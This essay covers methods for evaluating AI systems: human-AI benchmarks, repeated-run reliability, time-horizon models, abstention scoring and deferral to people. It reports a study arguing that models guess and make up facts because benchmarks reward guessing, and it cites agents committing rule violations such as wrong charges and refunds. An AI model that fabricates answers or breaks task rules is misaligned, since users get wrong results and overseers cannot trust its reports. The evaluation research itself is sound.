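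The mix of users matters too. According to The Decoder, experienced users were 8.7 percentage points less likely than new ones to only give Claude an instruction. The product may matter more than the model. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of business use through its programming interface was automation, compared with about 50% of use on the Claude.ai website.

The June edition from Anthropic (2026) compares products more closely, scoring how much Claude decides by itself from 1 to 5. Sessions in the coding agent Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than sessions in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork and one prompt in Claude Code. Most of the gap remained when Anthropic compared only sessions that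 used Sonnet models. A company could therefore change its augmentation share substantially by steering customers from one product to another, without changing the model.

Logs also leave out the tasks that people never bring to the AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that users choose tasks that suit the model, correct its output and do parts of the work themselves. Logs don't show what happens after the conversation either, so someone who asks for a draft in one line and then spends an hour rewriting it counts as delegating. The number of rounds is also ambiguous, since 13 rounds could mean a fruitful exchange or a model that kept getting it wrong.

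A developer can remove some of these problems by calculating the augmentation share separately for each type of task and combining the results with fixed weights. It can also assign users to models at random. Neither step measures whether anyone's work got better. A low augmentation share also doesn't necessarily mean that users are unhappy. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 users, those who delegated most were also the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and the meaning of their work.

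### Choosing tasks that workers want done

Another approach keeps the usual kind of test but changes the tasks. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey in which more than 1,500 US workers rated how much they would like AI to take over each of their duties. It covers 35 occupations with high ratings and contains 130 tasks based on the duties that workers wanted to hand over. Reporters, for instance, wanted help checking facts, so one task has the agent compare water-quality records from several years and prepare material for a story.

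The agent has an hour to produce its output and can't ask anyone for help. A judge model marks the output against an average of 35.6 yes-or-no criteria. These form chains of reasoning, and a chain earns credit only if the output meets every criterion in it. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code scored 45.9%, the highest of 36 combinations of model and software.

Li and colleagues present JobBench as a move from replacing workers to enhancing them, but it still scores agents on completing tasks without a person. Their selection process also tends to exclude tasks that need a person, because they kept a task only if several agents, over repeated runs, had collectively passed more than 90% of its marking chains. CentaurEval instead kept the tasks that models almost always fail.

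Asking workers what they want could still point developers towards tedious work and away from the parts of a job that people enjoy. But workers in the survey answered questions about one duty at a time. A reporter who would gladly give up fact-checking might answer differently if the same agent could also do the interviews and write the story.

For *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) chose 322 fairly simple jobs that clients had paid for on Upwork, the freelance marketplace where the researchers work. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job. Freelancers also marked the agents' work, and an agent that failed a job could receive the freelancer's comments and try again. VentureBeat reports that each round of review took 20 minutes on average.

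| Model | Jobs passed at first | Jobs passed after feedback | Gain in points | Retried jobs that passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 11.5 | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 12.4 | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 14.0 | 19.0% |

GPT-5 gained the most points, but it had many more failures to correct than Claude Sonnet 4, which fixed a larger share of the jobs it retried. Reporting only the gain would favor models that do badly on the first try.

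Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't let the agents retry the same jobs without feedback. If 10% of Claude's failures would have passed on a second try anyway, the comments account for only about 13 of the 23 percentage points. The comments also described which criteria the agent had missed, and freelancers marked the next attempt against the same list of criteria, which few real clients have.

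UpBench involves a person more than JobBench does, but like JobBench, it scores the agent's deliverable. It has no condition in which a freelancer does the job alone, so it can't measure uplift or synergy. It measures how much an expert can improve an agent's work, whereas a test of assistance would measure how much the agent improves the expert's.

### Checking a stand-in against people

Kulveit and colleagues propose a three-tier scheme that starts with standalone benchmarks, then uses stand-ins for people, and ends with real participants. The last tier is for testing systems close to release, or for establishing how well people and AI do together in a field where nobody has measured it.

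Testing a system with simulated users instead of people saves a lot of money, but if the results favor the worse version of the system, the developer will discard the better one before any person has tried it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that there are no widely trusted simulators of human users yet.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish two ways of using simulated participants. Researchers can adjust the prompts or the training until the simulation seems to behave like people, and then treat the two as interchangeable. This is useful for exploring ideas, but it lacks the statistical guarantees that researchers normally want when they test a hypothesis. Alternatively, they can collect some human data and use it to correct the simulated results. In its simplest form, the correction for a test of uplift is

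$$\hat{u}=\bar{s}_{N}+(\bar{h}_{n}-\bar{s}_{n})$$

where *s̄*<sub>N</sub> is the stand-in's average uplift on a large set of *N* tasks, and *h̄*<sub>n</sub> and *s̄*<sub>n</sub> are the average uplifts of people and the stand-in on *n* other tasks that both attempt. Suppose the stand-in gains 20 points on 1,000 tasks. On another 100 tasks it gains 22 points and people gain 12. The corrected estimate is 20 + (12 − 22) = 10 points. For this to work, both sets of tasks must be random samples from the same pool, and the participants must resemble the people who will use the system.

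The correction saves effort only if the stand-in and people tend to gain on the same tasks. If their gains vary equally from task to task and have a correlation of 0.8, the combined data in this example are as precise as results from 200 tasks done by people. With a correlation of 0.3, they are only as precise as results from about 67 such tasks, so the tester would do better to use the 100 human results alone.

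A benchmark that ranks models needs a further check, because a stand-in can get the average uplift right and still put the models in the wrong order. The tester should measure the uplift from several models, once with people and once with the stand-in, and compare the two rankings. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, so a stand-in that ranked them at random would have a 4% chance of matching the human order exactly or with just one pair of neighbours swapped. With so few models, anything less than near-perfect agreement is weak evidence that the stand-in works.

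Even near-perfect agreement with the human ranking means little if the tester tried many versions of the stand-in first. If 30 versions each ranked the five models at random, the chance that at least one would match the human ranking that closely is about 72%. The tester should therefore choose a version first, then check it on models and tasks that were not used to choose it.

Researchers can run some cheaper checks on a stand-in before any new human study. Vaccaro and colleagues found that uplift was higher when the AI explained itself, and lower among crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, than among other participants. A stand-in is suspect if it shows no benefit from explanations, or if it gains equally whether it plays a crowdworker or a specialist. However, these patterns come from comparing different experiments and may have other causes.

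Finally, a stand-in that passes all these checks can stop being reliable once developers train models against it. An assistant may learn to phrase its advice in the way one particular worker model follows best, which could raise its score without making it more useful to a person. After a round of such training, the tester should repeat the comparison with people, using the newly trained models.

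## Measuring reliability at high success rates

Testers can measure some of what matters to users without recruiting or simulating people. If an AI system prepared a club's accounts correctly in January, the treasurer will want to know how carefully to check February's. She can't judge that from an average success rate, which doesn't show whether the system succeeds every time on the tasks it can do.

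### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

*Pass@k* is the probability that a system succeeds at least once in *k* attempts at the same task. *Pass^k* is the probability that it succeeds on all *k*. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k\qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k=p^k$$

Two systems that each get 90% of monthly accounts right can fail in different ways. An erratic system has a 10% chance of getting any set of accounts wrong, whatever the club. A predictable one gets nine clubs in ten right every time and always fails the tenth, perhaps because that club keeps its records in a format the system can't read.

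| Attempts (*k*) | Erratic system, pass@k | Erratic system, pass^k | Predictable system, both scores |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 59% | 90% |
| 12 | almost 100% | 28% | 90% |

Over a year, the erratic system produces twelve correct sets of accounts for only 28% of clubs, while the predictable one does so for 90%. The predictable system is also easier to work with, because a treasurer who notices its first failure can do the accounts herself from then on. With the erratic system, she has to check every month.

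Real systems fall somewhere in between. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which the model either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs on a task. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

Which score to report depends on whether anyone can tell good attempts from bad ones. Pass@k is a reasonable score for formal mathematics, because a proof checker can discard the failed attempts. But pass@k makes a system look better than it is if users have to find the one good answer among five themselves. Where nobody checks the output, pass^k is the relevant score.

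To estimate pass^k, the tester runs each task *n* times, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and counts the successes *c*. The unbiased estimate for the task is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k}=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With six successes in eight runs of a task, the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. The tester averages these estimates over all tasks. Raising the observed 75% to the fourth power would instead give 32%, which is too high on average. A worse mistake is to average the success rates over all tasks first and then raise that average to the power *k*. For the predictable accounting system, this would give a pass^12 of 28% when the true figure is 90%.

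### The half-life model

METR publishes time horizons at success rates of 50% and 80%, but few people would leave a system alone with their accounts if it failed one time in five. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a way to work out horizons at higher success rates from the 50% horizon. He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the time a human would need. Statisticians call this rate of failure the hazard. If the hazard is *λ*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

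$$S(t)=e^{-\lambda t}$$

The horizon at success rate *q* is the length *T*<sub>q</sub> at which this chance equals *q*, so *T*<sub>q</sub> = −ln *q* / *λ*. Dividing by the same expression for 50% removes *λ*:

$$T_q=T_{50}\times\frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$$

The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, as in radioactive decay. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the formula gives the following.

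| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1 | 27 hours |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 2.3 minutes |

Ord explains this by treating a long task as a chain of subtasks, where failing any one means failing the whole task. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would also mean that agents are bad at recovering from their own mistakes. People seem to do better. In METR's data, they succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. Ord's model therefore predicts a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord points out that this could also happen because the data mix people of different ability.

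On this model, the 99% horizon is about six doublings behind the 50% horizon. Ord puts the delay at about four years if horizons double every seven months. With the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports for late 2026, the delay would be less than two years.

Ord checked his half-life model against METR's early results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error. Its predictions are less accurate for some later systems. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of almost four hours.

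Extrapolating to 99% is riskier still. For Opus 4.6, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. The S-shaped curve that METR uses, drawn through Opus 4.6's two published horizons, gives 19 seconds. I would not rely on either number, because both depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

Even the 80% horizons may overstate what AI can do in ordinary work, because METR's tasks are so tidy. Naam compares METR-based horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR-based figures are extrapolated from other benchmark scores, so the exact ratios don't mean much, but the method alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

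### Whether agents fail less as they go on

Later analyses replaced the constant hazard with one that can change over time, using the Weibull curve

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

where *s* sets the timescale. The hazard is constant if *κ* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *κ* is below 1. According to Zhao, Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, and Ord himself concluded in 2026 that agents' hazards probably decline.

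If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the declining hazard fails more often near the start, which makes it riskier for short tasks. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the 99% horizon is about 15 minutes if *κ* is 0.9 and 84 seconds if *κ* is 0.6.

Zhao argues that horizon curves can't show whether the hazard, the risk of failure per hour, declines within a task, because they mix tasks of different difficulty. Suppose that at each length, half of a benchmark's tasks are fiddly, with a half-life of one hour, and half are routine, with a half-life of 16 hours. The agent will succeed at 58% of the two-hour tasks and 45% of the four-hour ones. With a single constant hazard, doubling the length would square the success rate, so the four-hour figure would be only 34%. The agent's risk per hour never changes on any task, but someone who fitted one curve to all the tasks would conclude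 that it falls as the agent works, because the long tasks the agent completes are mostly routine ones.

Zhao proves a general version of this. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Claude Opus 4.6, METR's curve is compatible with a constant hazard on every task. If it is less than a quarter, the curve is also compatible with hazards that fall or rise.

Repeated runs provide some of the missing information. If every task has a constant hazard, the chance that four runs all succeed on a one-hour task equals the chance that a single run succeeds on a four-hour task. The horizon for pass^4 should therefore be 4 times shorter than the ordinary one, even if some tasks are much harder than others. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found it only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Taken at face value, this means hazards rise within tasks, the opposite of what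 the Weibull fits suggested.

But that reading assumes that the first hour of a long task is as easy as a one-hour task made up of the same steps. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step uses the previous result. The open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains of 24 steps, and 100 chains of 48 steps that began with the same 24, eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, showed an even larger drop at longer lengths.

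A longer task can be harder from the beginning, and a benchmark that records only the final result can't distinguish this from a risk of failure that grows as the agent works. Zhao's remedy is to choose a checkpoint in advance and record whether each run is still correct at that point.

When Zhao asked Qwen3-8B for steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct result of step 24, errors fell to about the level of an ordinary 24-step task. A person who confirms a result halfway through might therefore make a long job more reliable. Zhao used small open models and artificial arithmetic, so finding out would take an experiment on real work.

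### How many runs it takes to show 99%

Since extrapolation is so unreliable, a tester who wants to claim 99% reliability has to measure it. If a system fails 1% of the time, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is 0.99<sup>n</sup>. To exclude a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be below 5%:

$$0.99^{n}<0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n>\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298$$

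The tester therefore needs about 300 runs without a failure, or about 3,000 to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%. In general, *n* runs without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 3/*n*.

These are minimum numbers, and a good system can easily fail to meet them. One that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 runs without a failure. The tester can plan for this by allowing some failures and doing more runs. For example, 473 runs with at most one failure support the same claim, as do 628 with at most two. The tester must choose the number of runs in advance, because someone who keeps adding runs until the result looks good will eventually certify a system that isn't good enough.

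The runs must also be independent. Six runs on each of 50 tasks make 300 runs, but if the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, they give no more information than 50 runs would. Fifty runs without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 6%. To find rare failures, it is usually better to run many different tasks once than a few tasks many times. Repeated runs of the same task help show whether failures are erratic or predictable.

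Errors in a benchmark can hide how reliable a system is. If 2% of the tasks have a wrong answer key, a perfect system will score about 98%, and no number of runs will show that it is 99% reliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. On the remaining 26, models looked more accurate and better at judging their own work. A model that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

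At high success rates there are few failures, so the tester can inspect every one by hand. This catches tasks where good work is marked as bad, but not tasks where bad work is marked as good, so the tester should also inspect a random sample of the successes. Writing down beforehand what counts as a broken task helps the tester resist the temptation to excuse a real failure when it is the only one in 300 runs.

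METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and makes human completion times harder to measure reliably. Broken tasks and choices of method would also affect the result much more than they do at 50%.

Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Under the half-life model, the 99% horizon of a system with a 27-hour half-life falls in this range. If success is nearly the same at 2 minutes as at 30, a tiny change in the measured success rate could move the 99% horizon from one end of the range to the other. Reporting the success rate on tasks of a fixed length, such as 15 minutes, would make more sense than reporting the length at which success reaches 99%.

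Because the trends in time horizon at 50% and 80% success are very similar, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. That is a reasonable guess about how fast they grow, but it doesn't help a buyer who needs to know whether the 99% horizon today is ten minutes or 19 seconds.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Users need to know more than how often a system fails. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve metrics for them. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 clean τ-bench tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Each model attempted each task five times.

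| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Results in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, actions and cost | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether success survives rephrased instructions, tool faults and changed data formats | Most models already handled faults and formats well; modest gains on rephrasing |
| Predictability | Whether the model's stated confidence matches its results | Better calibration; better discrimination on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
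| Safety | How often the model breaks rules, and how badly | Far fewer violations |

The metric for consistent outcomes uses *p̂*<sub>t</sub>, the share of runs that succeed on task *t*, and averages over all *T* tasks:

$$C_{\text{out}}=1-\frac{4}{T}\sum_{t}\hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t)$$

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. The predictable accounting system would score 1 and the erratic one about 0.71 on average, although both are right 90% of the time. (A system that succeeded purely by coin flips would average 0.2 with five runs, so the bottom of the scale isn't zero.)

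Three other consistency metrics compare runs by their mix of actions, the order of those actions, and the resources they use, such as time and money. Models tended to take similar actions in each run, but in a different order. This matters to someone reviewing the work, because the model may have reached a familiar result through a sequence of steps the reviewer has not seen before.

Each robustness metric is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. If a model passes 80% of tasks as written and 60% when someone rephrases them, it scores 0.75. Rabanser and colleagues used five paraphrases of each task and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Surprisingly, most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when tasks were reworded.

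For predictability, the models rated their confidence after each task. *Calibration* measures whether, for example, tasks rated at 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time. *Discrimination* is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A model that succeeds at 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. Better calibration without better discrimination is therefore of limited use to someone who wants to hand only the doubtful cases to a person. The Brier score combines both measures in the average squared difference between confidence and outcome.

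To compute the safety score, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. If a model breaks a rule in 10% of tasks with an average severity of 0.5, it scores 0.95. They keep this score out of their overall average because otherwise a model that behaves well 99% of the time and does something disastrous the other 1% would look fine. The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds.

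Overall reliability, which averages the first three dimensions, improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. But part of the lack of progress on consistency could come from the formula. A model that always fails a hard task gets the full consistency score of 1. If its successor solves the task half the time, the expected score drops to 0.2, even though the newer model is more useful. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest this is because larger models have more ways of solving a task. Some of the smaller models may instead have failed more consistently. Anyone who uses the consistency metric should report it separately for tasks that the model usually passes.

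The study compares models with each other and wasn't large enough to certify any of them. Even if one had passed all 130 runs on τ-bench, that would only exclude failure rates above about 2.3%, and only if the runs were independent. Rabanser and colleagues used a single agent setup for each benchmark and had a model judge the safety violations.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Most models in the Princeton study were far from perfect on their tasks, so their inconsistency is perhaps unsurprising. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for inconsistency on questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google benchmark has 544 prompts, grouped into families of four closely related variants.

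The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When the score required them to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. The same models reached 100% on the corresponding pass@k score, so they could solve every family, but not reliably. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

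These numbers overstate how often the models fail at easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in at least one of four tries, and they also wanted failures that people would find absurd. The drop from about 97% to 86% is still informative because both figures come from the same questions. A developer who saw only the 97% might well use a system like this in an unattended process that reads thousands of pictures a day.

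### Does reliability follow from capability?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy because two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the erratic and predictable accounting systems do. A separate measure may add little if better models are also more reliable, and they accept that a model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but they say current models are far from this on realistic tasks.

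The objection is stronger than this reply makes it seem. In Kelly and colleagues' results, the gap between the pass@k score and the consistent score ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst. The half-life model also supports the objection, because halving the hazard doubles the horizon at every success rate. For a fixed task, waiting for a better model is probably a good way to get reliability.

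But people give AI harder tasks as it improves. If an agent's half-life doubles and its users start giving it tasks that are twice as long, it will fail as often as before. As long as people use each new model for work at the limit of its abilities, failures will remain common no matter how capable the models become.

The order of models at 50% success can differ from their order at higher rates. In METR's measurements, Claude Opus 4.6 has about twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12 hours against 5 hours 50 minutes. At 80%, Gemini is ahead, with 1 hour 30 minutes against 1 hour 10 minutes. The reversal may be noise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, so even its lead at that success rate isn't certain. But someone choosing between the two for hour-long tasks would do better to run a few hundred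 such tasks on each than to pick the model with the longer 50% horizon.

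## Scoring a system for abstaining or handing over to a person

A system that sometimes makes mistakes is much easier to work with if it stops when it is likely to be wrong. *Abstention* means declining to answer or act when the chance of error is too high. *Deferral* is abstention in which the system passes the case to a person to decide. Most benchmarks give no credit for either.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

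Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A guess with a 1% chance of being right scores 0.01 points on average, so it beats abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, however unsure the model is. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one could give partial credit. They argue that models keep making up facts partly because developers optimize them for tests that reward guessing. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

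Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before it answers, and to set a penalty that makes this the best policy. If the model is right with probability *p* and a wrong answer costs *c* points, answering earns on average

$$p-(1-p)\,c$$

Abstaining earns zero, so answering pays only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). For the break-even point to fall at a chosen threshold *t*, the penalty has to be

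$$c=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

When *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 95% likely to be right gains 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average by answering. At 90% it gains nothing, and at 80% it loses 1 point.

The rule changes the result for the two models that prepared accounts for 20 sports clubs. Without supervision, the model that asks questions got 12 right and left eight unanswered, while the model that guesses got 16 right and four wrong.

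| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that asks | Model that guesses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 12 | −20 |

The models tie at 0.5 because the guesses were right half the time. (Kalai and colleagues' paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and several national exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions for each question should state the threshold. Otherwise a developer has to guess how cautious the model should be, and no single model will be best for every penalty. They also want this scoring rule in mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests software repair, because a separate hallucination test will have little effect if every prominent leaderboard still rewards guessing.

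A stated threshold also lets a tester check whether the model follows it. The tester runs the same questions at several thresholds and looks at the answers the model withholds as the threshold rises. Answers it gives at 0.5 but withholds at 0.75 should be right between 50% and 75% of the time. If they are right 95% of the time, the model is withholding answers it should still give at 0.75. The average accuracy of all the answers wouldn't reveal this, because the easy questions raise it.

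Errors in the answer key distort scores more when the penalty for a wrong answer is high. If the key is wrong on two of 100 questions and the penalty is 9 points, a perfect model that answers every question scores 80, compared with 98 if there were no penalty.

The penalty also has to suit the task. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, points out that when a model is coding a new feature, an attempt can be useful even if it might not work. A low threshold makes sense if a test suite easily catches the failures, but a treasurer who will sign whatever she receives needs a high one.

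### Coverage and error

Engineers faced this choice long before language models. C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, showed in papers of 1957 and 1970 that the best policy is to reject a character whenever the probability of its likeliest reading falls below a fixed threshold. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, analysed the trade-off in general. The field is now usually called selective prediction, and it describes a system with two numbers:

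$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{cases answered}}{\text{all cases}}\qquad\qquad \text{selective error}=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{cases answered}}$$

To plot the error rate against the share of cases answered, the tester sorts the cases by the system's confidence and counts only the answers above a cut-off, then lowers the cut-off and recalculates the error rate. Suppose a system tries 100 cases. Its 50 most confident answers include one error, the top 80 include four, and all 100 include 16, so the error rate rises from 2% to 5% to 16% as the system answers more cases.

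| Coverage | Selective error | Score at *t* = 0.5 | Score at *t* = 0.9 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 2% | 48 | 40 |
| 80% | 5% | 72 | 40 |
| 100% | 16% | 68 | −60 |

The last two columns apply the threshold rule. With *φ* for coverage and *e* for selective error, the score per case is

$$\varphi\left(1-\frac{e}{1-t}\right)$$

At a threshold of 0.9, going from 50 answers to 80 does not change the score, because exactly 90% of the extra 30 answers are right. At a threshold of 0.5, those 30 answers are well worth having, but the last 20 are not.

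A second system could also get 84 of the 100 cases right but report the same confidence every time. Its selective error would be about 16% at any coverage. A buyer who can accept a 5% error rate could leave 80 cases to the first system and none to the second, even though both would score the same on an ordinary benchmark. Coverage at an error rate the buyer can accept is therefore more useful than the area under the whole curve, which averages over cut-offs that nobody would choose.

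The tester should choose the cut-off on one set of cases and measure the error rate on another, or the result will look too good. Even then, four errors in 80 answers are compatible with a true error rate as high as about 12%.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge and penalizes guessing. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, and a grader model marks each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The net score adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for an incorrect answer and gives zero for an abstention. This amounts to Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5.

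The firm also reports a *hallucination rate*, the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}$$

Leading models differ widely on it. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

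Astra's 59% is a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly, not of all its answers, so a model that knows a great deal can have a high rate and still make few mistakes. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, so it must be wrong on about 12% of them. Those 12 points out of the remaining 21 give a hallucination rate of about 57%. A model that knew only 40% of the answers and had a rate of 20% would also be wrong on 12% of the questions.

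A model can also get a low hallucination rate by hardly answering at all. Artificial Analysis reported that in September MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on an earlier version of the test, at 1%. Anyone comparing models needs at least the accuracy and the hallucination rate, and preferably also the share of all questions answered wrongly, which is easier to interpret than either.

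Combining accuracy and hallucination rate in one score can lower the score of a system that has improved. The firm's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (one minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. On 3,000 questions, Fable 5.2's results correspond to about 2,370 correct answers, 360 wrong ones and 270 partial answers or abstentions, which contribute 7.9 + 2.1 = 10.0 points to the index. If an improved version answered 90 of those 270 correctly and changed nothing else, its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 67%, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly, and those would fall from 630 to 540. Its contribution to the index would drop to 8.2 + 1.7 = 9.9 points, while its net score would rise from 67 to 70.

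Still, the index gives developers some reason to make their models abstain. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations. But Carbon, which came out a month later and ranked higher overall, has a higher hallucination rate than Argon (Franzen, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, 2026).

How readily a model guesses seems fairly easy to change. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that on the earlier questions, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The rate can also vary with reasoning effort, as with Gemini 4 Carbon, whose rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

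"Hallucination rate" has no standard meaning, though. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed the hallucination rates in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra later the same day, from 4.2% to 2% for Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures are so far from 51% and 92% that OpenAI must have been measuring something else. A buyer should ask for the formula and test questions behind each rate before comparing two of them.

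### When the person is likelier to be right

So far, the system has only needed to know how likely it is to be right. If a person will decide the cases it passes on, it also matters how likely the person is to be right. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, called the problem *learning to defer*. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train a system with "defer" as one of its possible outputs, using records of what an expert decided. If *a*(*x*) is the chance that the system is right on case *x* and *h*(*x*) the chance that the person is, the system should defer when

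$$h(x)>a(x)$$

This can differ a lot from handing over whatever the system finds hard. Suppose a club's accounts raise two questions. One is how to spread the cost of a new mower over several years, which the system gets right 60% of the time and the treasurer 40%. The other is what J. Smith's £300 was for, which the system gets right 85% of the time and the treasurer, who knows him, 99%.

| Rule | Mower | J. Smith | Expected number right |
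|---|---|---|---:|
| System decides both | System | System | 1.45 |
| Treasurer decides both | Treasurer | Treasurer | 1.39 |
| Defer if the system is below 80% | Treasurer | System | 1.25 |
| Defer if the treasurer is likelier to be right | System | Treasurer | 1.59 |

With the confidence threshold, the system passes the treasurer the one question she is bad at and keeps the one she could have answered at once. This does worse than having either the treasurer or the system answer everything. Neither answers the mower question well, so a club with access to an accountant should send that question to the accountant.

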